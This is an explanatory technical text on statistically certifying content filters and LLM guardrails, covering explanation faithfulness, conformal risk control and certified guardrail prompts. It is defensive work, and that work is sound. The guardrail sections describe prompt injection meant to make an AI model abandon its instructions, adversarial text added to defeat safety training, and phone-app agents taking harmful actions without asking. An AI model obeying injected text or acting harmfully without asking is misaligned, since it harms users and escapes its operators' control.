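An operator who generates an explanation for every blocked comment will want to know how reliable the explanations are overall. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes a measure of this called sufficiency. It is the probability that the classifier makes the same decision on an input x, drawn at random from the target distribution, and a second input x′, drawn at random from those that satisfy the rule generated for x. For anchors, sufficiency is the average precision of the rules, measured on real inputs instead of variants.

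To estimate it, Dasgupta and colleagues draw n inputs and generate a rule for each. Let N_i be the number of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule for input i, and let S_i be the number of those that also get the same decision as input i. Both numbers include input i itself, so the formula subtracts one:

estimated sufficiency = (1/n) Σ (S_i − 1) / (N_i − 1), summing over the n inputs

Suppose the forum samples 2,000 comments, and ten of them, not counting the blocked comment, contain both "killed" and "sick". If the filter blocks nine of those ten, the blocked comment contributes 0.9 to the sum. A comment whose rule matches no other comment in the sample contributes zero.

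Scoring such rules as zero makes the estimate cautious, and sometimes much too low. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )², summing over the rules π

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive the rule π as their explanation and q(π) is the share that satisfy it. The second term comes from rules that happen to match nothing else. With 1,000 sampled comments, a rule that covers 0.1% of comments has a 37% chance of matching none of the other 999, and then it scores zero even if the filter always follows it. With 5,000 comments, the chance is below 1%.

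In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 endpoints served as both classifier and explanation, so its true sufficiency was 1. But the estimate took about 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every input gets its own rule, no finite sample can distinguish a method whose sufficiency is 1 from one whose sufficiency is 0.5.

They also tested explanations of a simple classifier for film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

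| Explanation | Estimated sufficiency | Reviews whose explanation was unique |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.71 | 50% |
| Anchors | 0.61 | 44% |
| The first word of the review | 0.48 | 39% |
| All the words of the review | 0.00 | 100% |

Some anchors matched no other review in the sample and therefore scored zero, so the 0.61, though far below the 95% target, doesn't mean that anchors failed on 39% of matching reviews. The average precision of the anchors that did match other reviews could be anywhere from about 61%, if this happened for very few reviews, to 100%, if it happened for 39% of them, which the last column allows. An evaluator could resolve this by reporting how many anchors matched nothing and the average precision of the rest.

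An overall score can also be misleadingly high for safety classifiers. The forum's filter allows 95% of comments, and Anchors often returns an empty rule for an allowed comment. If every allowed comment got the empty rule, those rules would each have a precision of 95% and would together contribute 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, to the forum's sufficiency, even if every rule for a blocked comment were worthless. An operator who cares about blocks should calculate the measure for blocked comments alone.

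### Rules extracted from guardrails

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies rules to real guardrails, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. Its method, GloVE, produces a set of rules for the whole model instead of one rule per input. The rules use concepts rather than words as conditions, and a typical rule predicts a label if one concept is present, even if certain other concepts are also present.

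The paper evaluates these rules by their fidelity, which *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) defines as the share of inputs on which the rules give the same label as the model. For one of the guardrails, GloVE's rules had a fidelity of 98% on HarmBench, 88% on AgentHarm and 71% on BeaverTails, three datasets of harmful or partly harmful material. A competing method, GELPE, reached 34%, 61% and 71%.

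High fidelity is easy when nearly all the labels are the same. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, so if a guardrail flags 98% of them, a single rule that labels everything harmful would have 98% fidelity too. The 71% fidelity on BeaverTails, which mixes harmful and harmless answers, is probably a better guide to how well the rules would predict decisions on varied traffic. Fidelity also describes a whole set of rules, so a moderator can't use it to certify the one rule that applied to a particular message.

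*Rule By Example* (2023) uses rules to help train a hate-speech classifier and to show which rules lay behind its decisions. One of the rule sets, when used alone to detect hate speech, had poor precision and recall on all three datasets. Those scores measure how well the rules detect hate speech, so they don't show how well a rule predicts what an existing filter will do.

### A test for the forum's rule

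An analyst can test a rule on a safety classifier in four steps, using only the classifier's decisions on messages that satisfy the rule.

1. Write down the rule, the version of the filter, the threshold, the sample size and δ, and then change none of them. The rule has to be exact enough for a program to apply, so the analyst must decide whether "Killed", "killer" and "sickest" count as matches.
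2. Collect fresh messages that match the rule, including those that the filter blocks. A message is fresh if nobody used it to find or adjust the rule. If there are more matches than the test needs, choose among them at random.
3. Run the messages through the frozen filter and count the disagreements. For a rule that predicts a block, a disagreement is a message that the filter allows.
4. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the disagreement rate, and report it with the count and the dates that the messages cover.

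Old messages can still be used to test a rule if they played no part in finding it. An analyst who found the rule by blanking words in one comment can test it straight away on the rest of last year's log, but one who read through the log for ideas has to wait for new comments.

Suppose the forum's analyst waits about ten weeks for 200 new comments with both "killed" and "sick", and the filter allows 9 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 4.5%, so the observed precision is 95.5%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 7.7%, so the analyst can certify a precision of at least 92.3% for comments like those in the sample, with a 5% failure probability. The analyst can't certify 95%, even though the observed precision is higher than that. With 200 comments, certifying 95% would allow at most four disagreements, and a rule with a true precision of 99% would pass that test about 95% of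 the time. If the disagreement rate stayed at 4.5%, the analyst would need more than 5,000 matching comments to certify 95%, which would take over five years.

The result also deserves a closer look, because the filter allowed only 1% of matching comments last year. If that were still the true rate, a sample of 200 would contain nine or more disagreements only about once in 4,700 tests. Members may be writing differently, or the supplier may have updated the filter.

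Suppose the analyst reads the nine comments and finds that six of them quote somebody, as in "My dad's review: 'They killed it. Sick band.'" Adding the condition "and no quotation marks" to the rule would remove those six disagreements. But the analyst chose that condition by reading these comments, so they no longer count as unseen inputs for the new rule. The analyst could accurately report three disagreements among the remaining comments in this sample, but certifying the new rule requires another sample.

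The bound also assumes that the comments are independent. If one member posts 30 of the 200 in the same style, the filter will probably treat them alike, as with variants from one template. The analyst can keep one randomly chosen comment per member. This changes the claim slightly, from one about a typical comment to one about a typical member who writes such a comment.

### Rules that seldom apply

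A rule that covers few messages is slow to test. If a rule covers 0.1% of messages, the analyst has to go through about 59,000 messages on average to find 59 matches, the smallest sample that can certify a precision of 95%. To have a 95% chance of finding that many, the analyst needs about 72,000 messages.

| Coverage | Messages needed for 59 matches | Messages needed for 200 matches | Time for 59 matches on the forum |
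|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 2,000 | 1 day |
| 0.5% (the two-word rule) | 11,800 | 40,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 200,000 | 3.5 months |
| 0.01% | 590,000 | 2,000,000 | 3 years |

To test a rule made of words, a program can search a large log in seconds, and only the matches have to go through the filter. Testing a rule made of concepts, such as those from GloVE, takes more work, because a person or another model has to judge whether each of the 59,000 messages contains the concept. Mistakes in those judgments would also put the wrong messages in the sample.

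The software may not warn the analyst that a rule rarely applies. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard code for text looks for the shortest anchor and does not calculate coverage, which can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts. Even a two-word rule may match almost nothing if one of the words is unusual. The analyst can easily count matches in an old log to estimate how long a test would take.

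If the forum has many rare rules, it can test them as a group. For example, 100 rules that each match 20 comments a year would together match about 77 comments in two weeks. That is enough for a certificate if the filter follows the matching rule every time. The certificate would cover the group's average precision, weighted by how often each rule applies. A few rules could still be wrong most of the time, so the forum shouldn't use the certificate to tell a poster that a particular rule is reliable.

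Choosing rules that cover different inputs makes better use of a limited number of tests. In Ribeiro and colleagues' re-arrest data, a single anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% of test records on average, but ten anchors that a program picked for their combined coverage together covered about half. The forum could likewise start with the few rules that together account for most of its blocked comments.

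## Bounding how often a classifier misses harmful content

To measure how much harmful content the filter lets through, the analyst needs a calibration set of labelled comments, and counts how many of the harmful ones the filter allows. Comparing a rule with the filter's own decisions can't provide this measurement.

### Setting a threshold from 100 harmful comments

Suppose the music forum randomly samples 100 comments that moderators labelled harmful last year, and the lowest score among them is 0.31. If the forum lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.31 and blocks every comment at or above it, it catches all 100. Some future harmful comments will score lower, but the analyst can put an upper bound on how many.

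Take any miss rate p, and let t be the score that a share p of all harmful comments fall below. The new threshold is above t only if all 100 sampled comments scored above t, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

The miss rate at the new threshold is therefore at most 2.95%, with a failure probability of 5%. An analyst would get the same figure from 100 clean tests at a threshold fixed in advance. Choosing a threshold by looking at the sample normally invalidates that formula. The formula holds here because the analyst decided beforehand to use the lowest score, and only the value of that score came from the sample.

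The same argument applies if the threshold is the second-lowest score, the fifth-lowest, or in general the k-th lowest. The classifier then misses k − 1 of the sampled comments, and the bound is the Clopper–Pearson limit for k − 1 failures. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm, calls this approach the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. The forum has to choose k before seeing the scores. It can lower the threshold afterwards, since that only reduces misses, but the bound would no longer hold if it raised the threshold.

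Catching all 100 comments can mean blocking many harmless ones, because a single oddly worded insult can lower the threshold for every comment. When Kezins and colleagues' BERT classifier caught every harmful test text, it also blocked more than half of the harmless texts, so most operators will want to allow a few misses.

### Guarantees that hold on average

A new harmful comment's score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions among the 100 sampled scores. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest sampled score, the filter misses the comment when its score lands in one of the ten lowest positions, which has a probability of 10/101, or 9.9%. An operator with a target miss rate of 10% might therefore choose the tenth-lowest score.

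*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends this reasoning from yes-or-no misses to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises when the classifier becomes stricter. The forum could, for example, count a missed threat as 1 and a missed insult as 0.2. If L_i(t) is the loss on sampled comment i at threshold t, the method picks the highest t for which

( L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 treats the next comment as if it were certain to be a complete miss. If the analyst could see that comment's real loss, the sum would be no larger, so the formula would allow the same threshold or a higher one. At that threshold the average loss over all n + 1 comments would be at most α, and since any of them could equally well have been the new one, its expected loss would be at most α too. The threshold actually chosen is no higher, so its expected loss can't be worse.

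The argument requires only that the sampled and new comments be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds the condition that the trained model stay fixed throughout.

However, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the resulting guarantee is an average over both the new input and the draw of the calibration set. The forum draws only one calibration set and uses the threshold it produces. The table shows what can happen with 100 harmful comments.

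| Threshold | Sampled comments missed | Average miss rate over many draws | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Chance that the miss rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0 | 1.0% | 2.95% | 0.003% |
| Fifth-lowest score | 4 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Tenth-lowest score | 9 | 9.9% | 15.2% | 45% |

If the forum sets its threshold at the tenth-lowest score, its miss rate will average at most 10% across calibration draws, but almost half of those draws would produce a filter that misses more than 10% of harmful content. To be 95% confident of staying below 10%, the forum has to use the fifth-lowest score. The average guarantee suits a company that calibrates hundreds of filters and cares about the total, while a forum that calibrates once a year is better served by the stricter guarantee.

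Conformal risk control also makes it easy to bound the wrong rate. *CORA* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that operate phone apps, and counts a loss whenever an agent carries out a harmful action without asking. With α at 1%, this limits the harmful actions that agents carry out to 1% of all proposed actions. *CORA* makes the stronger claim that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, carries out 200 and asks about the rest, ten harmful executions are 1% of the proposals but 5% of the autonomous actions. On the forum, the 1,000 harmful comments that the filter allowed are 0.5% of all comments and 10% of the harmful ones. To bound the miss rate, the analyst has to calibrate on harmful comments alone.

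### Testing settings one by one

Lowering the threshold for flagging content never increases misses. Many other changes to a classifier, such as rewriting the instructions for a language model that judges texts, can increase or reduce them. *Learn then Test* (2021) covers such changes by testing, for each setting, the hypothesis that the miss rate is too high. A setting is acceptable only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

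The analyst lists the settings in advance and assumes that each one has a miss rate above α. The analyst then calculates a p-value for each setting. If a setting misses k of m harmful examples, its p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer misses if the miss rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting's miss rate is no higher than α. Finally, the analyst applies a correction that keeps the chance of certifying any setting with a miss rate above α below δ.

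One option is the Bonferroni correction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also describes fixed-sequence testing, which can be much less conservative. The analyst orders the settings beforehand, ideally from safest to riskiest, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

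Suppose the forum tries ten thresholds on its 100 harmful comments, with a target of 10% and δ at 5%. If it divides δ by ten, it can certify only thresholds with two or fewer misses. If it starts from the lowest threshold and works upwards, it can certify thresholds with up to four misses.

### Certifying a guardrail's instructions

Jawad and colleagues use Learn-then-Test on guardrails that return no score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. For instance, neither Anthropic's interface for Claude nor OpenAI's reasoning models provide the probabilities of the model's words. The operator can still change the system prompt, the written instructions on what to block.

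Their first method, CPS, has four steps.

1. Split the labelled examples at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
2. Draw 20 random samples from the training part and run an automatic prompt optimizer on each, which gives 20 prompts.
3. Run every prompt on the attacks in the certification part, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson limit on its miss rate at a failure probability of δ/20.
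4. Among the prompts whose limit is at or below the target, choose the one that allows the most harmless certification examples. If there are none, return nothing.

The proof assumes that the attacks in the certification part are independent random draws from the attacks the guardrail will receive, and likewise for the harmless examples. The model must also always give the same output for the same text.

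With δ at 10%, δ/20 is 0.5%. Certifying a prompt at a target miss rate of 10% therefore requires at least 51 attacks, even if the prompt misses none of them, because the number of attacks m must satisfy 0.9^m ≤ 0.005. A prompt tested alone would need 22. A test with 51 attacks would also reject many good prompts, because one with a true miss rate of 2% catches all 51 only 36% of the time.

CPS also comes with a guarantee about harmless texts, but it is weak. It says that the chosen prompt's pass rate is within ε of the best certified prompt's, where

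ε = √( 2 ln(2N/δ_U) / b )

Here N is the number of prompts, b is the number of harmless certification examples, and δ_U is a second failure probability. With 20 prompts, 897 harmless examples and δ_U at 10%, ε is nearly 12 percentage points. The best certified prompt is not guaranteed to perform well.

### Searching with a protected calibration set

If none of the 20 prompts is good enough, CPS can't create a better one. The second method, CRISP, starts from one simple prompt and uses certification results to guide its search. In each round, a language model makes up to two rewrites, one meant to make a certified prompt block fewer harmless texts and the other meant to make an uncertified prompt miss fewer attacks. For each rewrite, the model works from a handful of the prompt's mistakes on the training examples.

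This creates the problem of rules invented in response to earlier results. Each answer from the certification set reveals something about those particular attacks, and a long search could end up with a prompt that handles them well and others badly. CRISP limits what the search learns with a procedure called Guess-and-Check:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the new prompt's miss rate from the training attacks. If it is above the target, reject the prompt without touching the certification attacks.
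2. Otherwise, calculate the limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is higher, release the training limit. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training limit is not higher, release a rounded version of the certification result plus a safety margin, and record a failed check. Once the remaining failure probability is too small to allow any useful rounding, stop the search.

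Since each check has only a limited number of possible answers, one could in principle draw up a tree of every sequence of answers and the prompt that would follow it, before looking at a single certification attack. The real attacks only determine which branch the search takes. The union correction then works as usual, with shares of δ spread over the whole tree. If no check has failed so far, check number i gets

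β_i = δ · (6/π²)² / i²

With δ at 10%, the first check has a failure probability of 3.7%, the third 0.4% and the twentieth 0.009%. CRISP is therefore more lenient than CPS for the first two checks and stricter from the third onwards. If the classifier misses no attacks, certifying a miss rate of at most 10% takes 32 attacks at the first check and 89 at the twentieth.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection, meaning text meant to make an AI model abandon its instructions. In the BIPIA dataset, the attacks are embedded in other content, such as documents. In the much smaller Deepset dataset, they are in the user's message. Each cell gives the share of test attacks missed, then the share of harmless test examples allowed.

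| Judging model | Target | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% | None certified | 2%, 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | None certified | 1%, 78% | None certified | 4%, 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | None certified | 14%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
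| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test examples. By comparison, the simple starting prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o-mini. Prompts from three ordinary optimizers, which aim for average accuracy, missed 19% to 37%. The best dedicated classifier, PIGuard, missed 15% and allowed 86% of harmless texts. CRISP missed 11% at a target of 20%, but the test included only 294 attacks, so its lead over PIGuard could be chance.

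CPS returned nothing in four of the twelve settings, while CRISP always certified something. The four failures probably have different causes. Deepset's certification set was so small that, at a target of 10%, a prompt could miss only 3.4% of the attacks and still be certified. On BIPIA, which had 903 attacks, the limit was 7.4%. At a target of 20%, the BIPIA limit was about 16.5%, and all 20 prompts for GPT-5.4-mini missed more than that. A larger certification set would have helped on Deepset, but on BIPIA CPS mainly needed better prompts.

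Certification with CRISP can also mean blocking many harmless texts. At the 10% target on BIPIA, its prompt for GPT-4o-mini blocked 42% of harmless texts, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%. Small training sets restrict CRISP's search. Deepset had 58 training attacks, and at a 10% target, even a prompt that catches all 58 can't pass the first stage from the fifth check onwards, so at most four prompts per search could reach the certification attacks.

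In a separate BIPIA run with a target of 20%, the search stopped helping within ten rounds. The first rewrite was already certifiable but allowed only 50% of harmless test examples. The prompt chosen after ten rounds allowed 83%, and 30 more rounds didn't change the choice.

CPS and CRISP also kept their miss rates below the 30% target on two tasks that involve screening a model's replies. For replies that leak a confidential system prompt, CPS missed 21% and CRISP missed 8%, but CRISP allowed only 60% of harmless replies, compared with 78% for CPS. For replies that disclose personal information, CPS missed 15% and CRISP missed 22%, and both allowed over 95% of harmless replies.

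### What repeated splits can test

A single test set can't confirm a failure probability, because the certificate either holds or fails that one time. Jawad and colleagues therefore ran their check on 50 random splits, and no certificate failed at a target of 20% or 30%.

Repeated splits are a good test of the procedure. If the adaptive search leaked too much information, or the code had a serious mistake, prompts would tend to do worse on the test attacks than their certificates allow. But this test would miss smaller problems. The average test miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets, so a bound could have been several points too low without any visible violation. The 50 runs also covered only CRISP, with one judging model and one dataset.

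Using more splits can't establish that BIPIA resembles the attacks a company will face, because every split draws its calibration and test examples from the same pool, with the same labels and kinds of attack. If the pool contains no attacks in Finnish, a prompt that misses every Finnish attack can still pass on all 50 splits. An operator could learn more by calibrating once on last year's traffic and testing once on this month's.

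### Limiting false alarms instead

A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a bound on misses is useful only alongside some measure of over-blocking. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, put the guarantee on the other side. They calibrate on legitimate emails alone and limit how often a phishing filter flags them. For a new email x with a suspicion score s(x), they calculate

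p(x) = (1 + number of calibration emails scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag the email if p(x) is at most α. This is the rank argument again, applied to harmless examples, so the guarantee is an average over calibration draws.

They compared this with a threshold tuned on separate validation data, using 2,000 calibration emails and a false-alarm target of 1%.

| Source of the score | False alarms, tuned threshold | False alarms, *ConformalGuard* | Bad emails caught, tuned threshold | Bad emails caught, *ConformalGuard* |
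|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two general-purpose models, both now old, gave very coarse scores. GPT-4o's scores took only ten different values, so every available threshold flagged either almost nothing or too much. Averaging three randomized runs per email produced 105 different values and raised the share of bad emails caught to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. An operator can check for this problem by counting the distinct scores in a calibration set.

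Bista and colleagues also show that an average guarantee is unreliable when the calibration sample is small. With 100 calibration emails, BERT's false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% but had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some samples gave rates well above 1%. In theory, a filter with finely graded scores would exceed 1% in about 37% of samples of that size (0.99^100). With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points.

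The guarantee doesn't cover the share of bad emails caught, so GPT-4o could meet the target and still miss 44% of them. The guarantee also depends on where the legitimate emails come from. When BERT's calibration emails came from one public archive and the test emails from another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%.

### Targets that calibration cannot reach

Some operators let the classifier decide only the clear cases and send the rest to people. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many cases they must send. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all inputs and the operator wants an error rate of at most α on those it handles alone, the share it hands over must be at least

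(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the best case, the operator sends people only inputs that the classifier would get wrong. If a share a of inputs goes to people, the classifier decides the remaining 1 − a and gets μ − a wrong, and setting (μ − a)/(1 − a) equal to α gives the formula. The forum's filter misses 10% of harmful comments at a threshold of 0.8. To get the miss rate down to 5% among the harmful comments that the filter decides alone, moderators must review at least 5.3% of all harmful comments. In practice they would have to review far more, plus many harmless comments, because the filter's output doesn't show which of its decisions are wrong. Lowering the threshold avoids this minimum because it changes the decisions themselves, but it increases over-blocking.

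Kotte tested the idea on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, not on safety classifiers. The experiments covered 716 configurations of six language models, eight datasets, six confidence scores and four error targets from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, a bound that uses the variance of the observed errors certified 72, and one based on betting certified 80. The betting method starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each calibration example that the error will be below the target. If the true error rate is above the target, the stake has at most a probability of δ of reaching 1/δ, so reaching it justifies a certificate. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target in the main test.

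Most configurations failed because the models made too many errors, and a better bound made little difference. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose errors varied least, mostly because errors were rare, and only 8 of the other 628. An operator can therefore save time by measuring the plain error rate first. If that rate is above the target, the formula gives the minimum number of cases that people would have to handle.

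These certificates also failed on new data. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the result to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

### Averages worded as promises about every input

Some published theorems sound stronger than what their proofs establish. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that adds a warning and a short explanation to suspicious requests instead of blocking them. The main model then receives this advice along with the request and answers. This reduces unnecessary refusals, but the model might still give a harmful answer despite the warning, so they want to bound the extra risk compared with blocking.

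Their method is to collect N flagged requests, measure the share β̂ that get a harmful answer despite the warning, and add Hoeffding's margin. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk with advice(x) ≤ risk with blocking(x) + β̂ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ), for every x

"For every x" doesn't follow, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the average over requests. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 flagged requests. With δ at 5%, the margin is 4.3 points, so the theorem limits the extra risk to 9.3% for every request. But the model might always refuse 95% of requests and always answer the other 5%, which are all about one type of weapon. The extra risk would then be 100% for a request about that weapon, even though the average is about 5%. The theorem would hold for each request only if the model were equally likely to ignore the warning whatever the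 request was.

Huang and colleagues also state the result for the average over all inputs, and that version is sound if the N requests are a random sample of flagged ones. Their second theorem does hold for every input, but it requires the system to force the model to refuse whenever the guardrail flags a request, so the guardrail is again just blocking requests.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) has a similar gap. Its system checks a language model's answer roughly sentence by sentence as the model writes it. If a guardrail flags a sentence, the system deletes it and tries again. The paper calculates an upper limit from the average risk score on calibration prompts, and states that the risk of an output is below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. But the proof uses inequalities for a mean, so it bounds the average risk and not the risk of a single output. If 95% of answers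 have a risk of 0 and 5% have a risk of 1, the mean is 5%, and a large sample might give a limit of 6%, which one answer in 20 would still exceed however small δ is.

The results are encouraging as statements about the average. Kang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of harmful requests, with text added to defeat the model's safety training. Every configuration they tried stayed below the 10% risk target. The system took about seven seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten answers and keeping the safest.

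### When the labels are wrong

*C-SafeGen* uses a guardrail model to score risk and, by default, uses the same guardrail to choose which sentences to delete. Suppose a language model gives 100 harmful answers and the guardrail flags 90 of them. The system rewrites those 90 and releases the other ten unchanged. The measured risk is close to zero because the same guardrail gives those ten low risk scores. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. Their bound is another measure of agreement, and turning it into a bound on harm would require independent labels.

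Human labels also contain errors, and the direction of the bias depends on the type of error. If moderators label harmless comments as harmful, the measured miss rate is usually too high. Suppose 5% of the forum's "harmful" calibration comments are actually harmless, and the filter correctly allows nearly all of them. If the true miss rate is 10%, the analyst would measure about 14.5%, so the bound would still hold but would be higher than necessary.

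Overlooking harmful comments is more dangerous, because moderators and filters tend to struggle with the same ones, such as veiled threats and insults in slang. Suppose the forum received 10,000 harmful comments and the filter missed 1,000, but moderators overlooked 500, including 400 that the filter also missed. The labelled set then has 9,500 harmful comments and 600 misses, for a measured miss rate of 6.3% instead of the true 10%. A larger sample would make the analyst more confident in the measured rate without correcting the error.

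The analyst can allow for this if there is a limit on how much harm the moderators overlook. If they overlook at most a share ε of harmful comments, and the miss rate on labelled ones is r, then

true miss rate ≤ (1 − ε) · r + ε

since in the worst case the filter missed every comment that the moderators did. With r at 6.3% and ε at 5%, the limit is 11%, which correctly includes the true 10%.

Finding ε requires reading many comments, because the overlooked harmful ones are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones. If a careful second reviewer checks 1,000 random comments labelled harmless and finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the share of overlooked harm is 0.3%. But 0.3% of 190,500 comments is about 570, which would be more than 5% of all the harmful comments on the forum.

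Published label checks are often small. Huang and colleagues had two people review 128 examples from their dataset of over 208,000. One agreed with every label and the other disagreed with one. Even with no disagreements, and assuming a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the label error rate is 2.3%. That is good enough for training a guardrail, but label errors at that rate could outnumber the real misses in a test of whether a filter misses at most 1% of harmful content.

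### When one kind of harm is rare

As the classifier for child abuse images showed, an overall bound can hide a high miss rate in one group. The rarer the group, the less the bound limits its miss rate. Suppose 300 of the forum's 10,000 harmful comments are threats of violence, and the filter misses 180 of them, or 60%. It misses 820 of the other 9,700, or 8.5%. The overall miss rate is still 10%, and a random sample of 100 harmful comments would contain only about three threats.

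If the overall miss rate is at most α, the miss rate for a category that makes up a share s of harmful comments is at most α/s. With α at 10%, a category that makes up half of harmful comments has a miss rate of at most 20%. For threats, which make up 3% of harmful comments, the formula gives more than 100%, so the overall bound doesn't rule out a filter that misses every threat.

The operator can instead certify each category separately. With ten categories and a total δ of 5%, each category gets 0.5%, so certifying a miss rate of at most 10% takes 51 examples per category without a miss, or at least 510 in total. Finding 51 threats by random sampling would take about 1,700 harmful comments. If moderators have already recorded the type of harm, the analyst can draw 51 threats directly from the archive, but must then weight the categories by their real shares when calculating the overall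 miss rate.

The same shortage affects more elaborate methods. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a way of correcting a model's predictions so that they are right on average within each of several groups. The guarantee allows a remaining error in each group that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. The allowed error is therefore ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of inputs as for one that makes up 10%.

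The same problem arises when over-blocking differs between groups of users. Jawad and colleagues choose between certified prompts by the share of all harmless texts they allow, and warn that this figure may hide unequal error rates across groups. On the forum, the prompt that allows the largest share could still block most comments in which queer members describe themselves, because such comments are so rare. To rule this out, an analyst needs a labelled sample of those comments.

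## Guarantees that cover every input in a region

If a poster kept rewording an abusive comment, the forum would want to know that the filter blocks every version within some limit, such as those that change at most three words. A 200-word comment has about 10^18 such versions with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, far too many to test. The solvers that search small models for exceptions to a rule can't handle a modern language model either. But a few thousand runs of the filter can be enough to cover all 10^18 texts if the forum replaces the filter with a modified one.

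### Taking a vote over masked copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the old classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Researchers first used it on images, where the noise is a random amount added to each pixel. Suppose these amounts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the old classifier gives its top answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. As *Text-CRS* (2023) explains, the new classifier's answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

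R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Nobody can add a small number to a word, so the text versions hide words instead. Suppose the new filter masks each word of a comment independently with probability ρ. Let x be the comment and x′ a version in which a poster has replaced k words, and apply the same random mask to both. With probability ρ^k, the mask hides all k replaced words. The two masked copies are then identical, so the old filter must treat them the same way. It can treat them differently only if at least one replaced word stays visible, which has probability 1 − ρ^k. The share of copies that the old filter blocks therefore can't fall by more than that:

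share(x′) ≥ share(x) − (1 − ρ^k)

If the right-hand side is above one half, the new filter also blocks x′, no matter which k words the poster replaced or what the new words are.

Suppose the mask hides 90% of words and the old filter blocks 90% of the masked copies. Replacing three words can lower that share by at most 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percentage points. At least 62.9% of the copies are still blocked, so the forum's guarantee holds for three replaced words.

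With a masking rate of 50%, this bound cannot certify anything. Replacing one word can lower the share by 50 points, so even a unanimous vote might fall to exactly one half, which isn't a majority. *CR-UTP* (2024) reaches the same limit by considering trigger words that fool a classifier whenever they are visible, in which case the vote gives the right answer only if the mask hides each trigger word more than half the time.

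| Masking rate | Share needed for 1 word | For 3 words | For 6 words | Most words it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 0 |
| 80% | 70.0% | 98.8% | Impossible | 3 |
| 90% | 60.0% | 77.1% | 96.9% | 6 |
| 95% | 55.0% | 64.3% | 76.5% | 13 |

A 200-word comment has 2^200 possible masks, so the forum has to use a random sample to estimate what share of the masked copies the old filter blocks. If the filter blocks 920 of 1,000 sampled copies, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on that share is just over 90%, with a failure probability of 5%. That failure probability applies only to the estimate for this one comment. The step from the estimate to 10^18 other texts is proved mathematically, so it adds no further chance of error.

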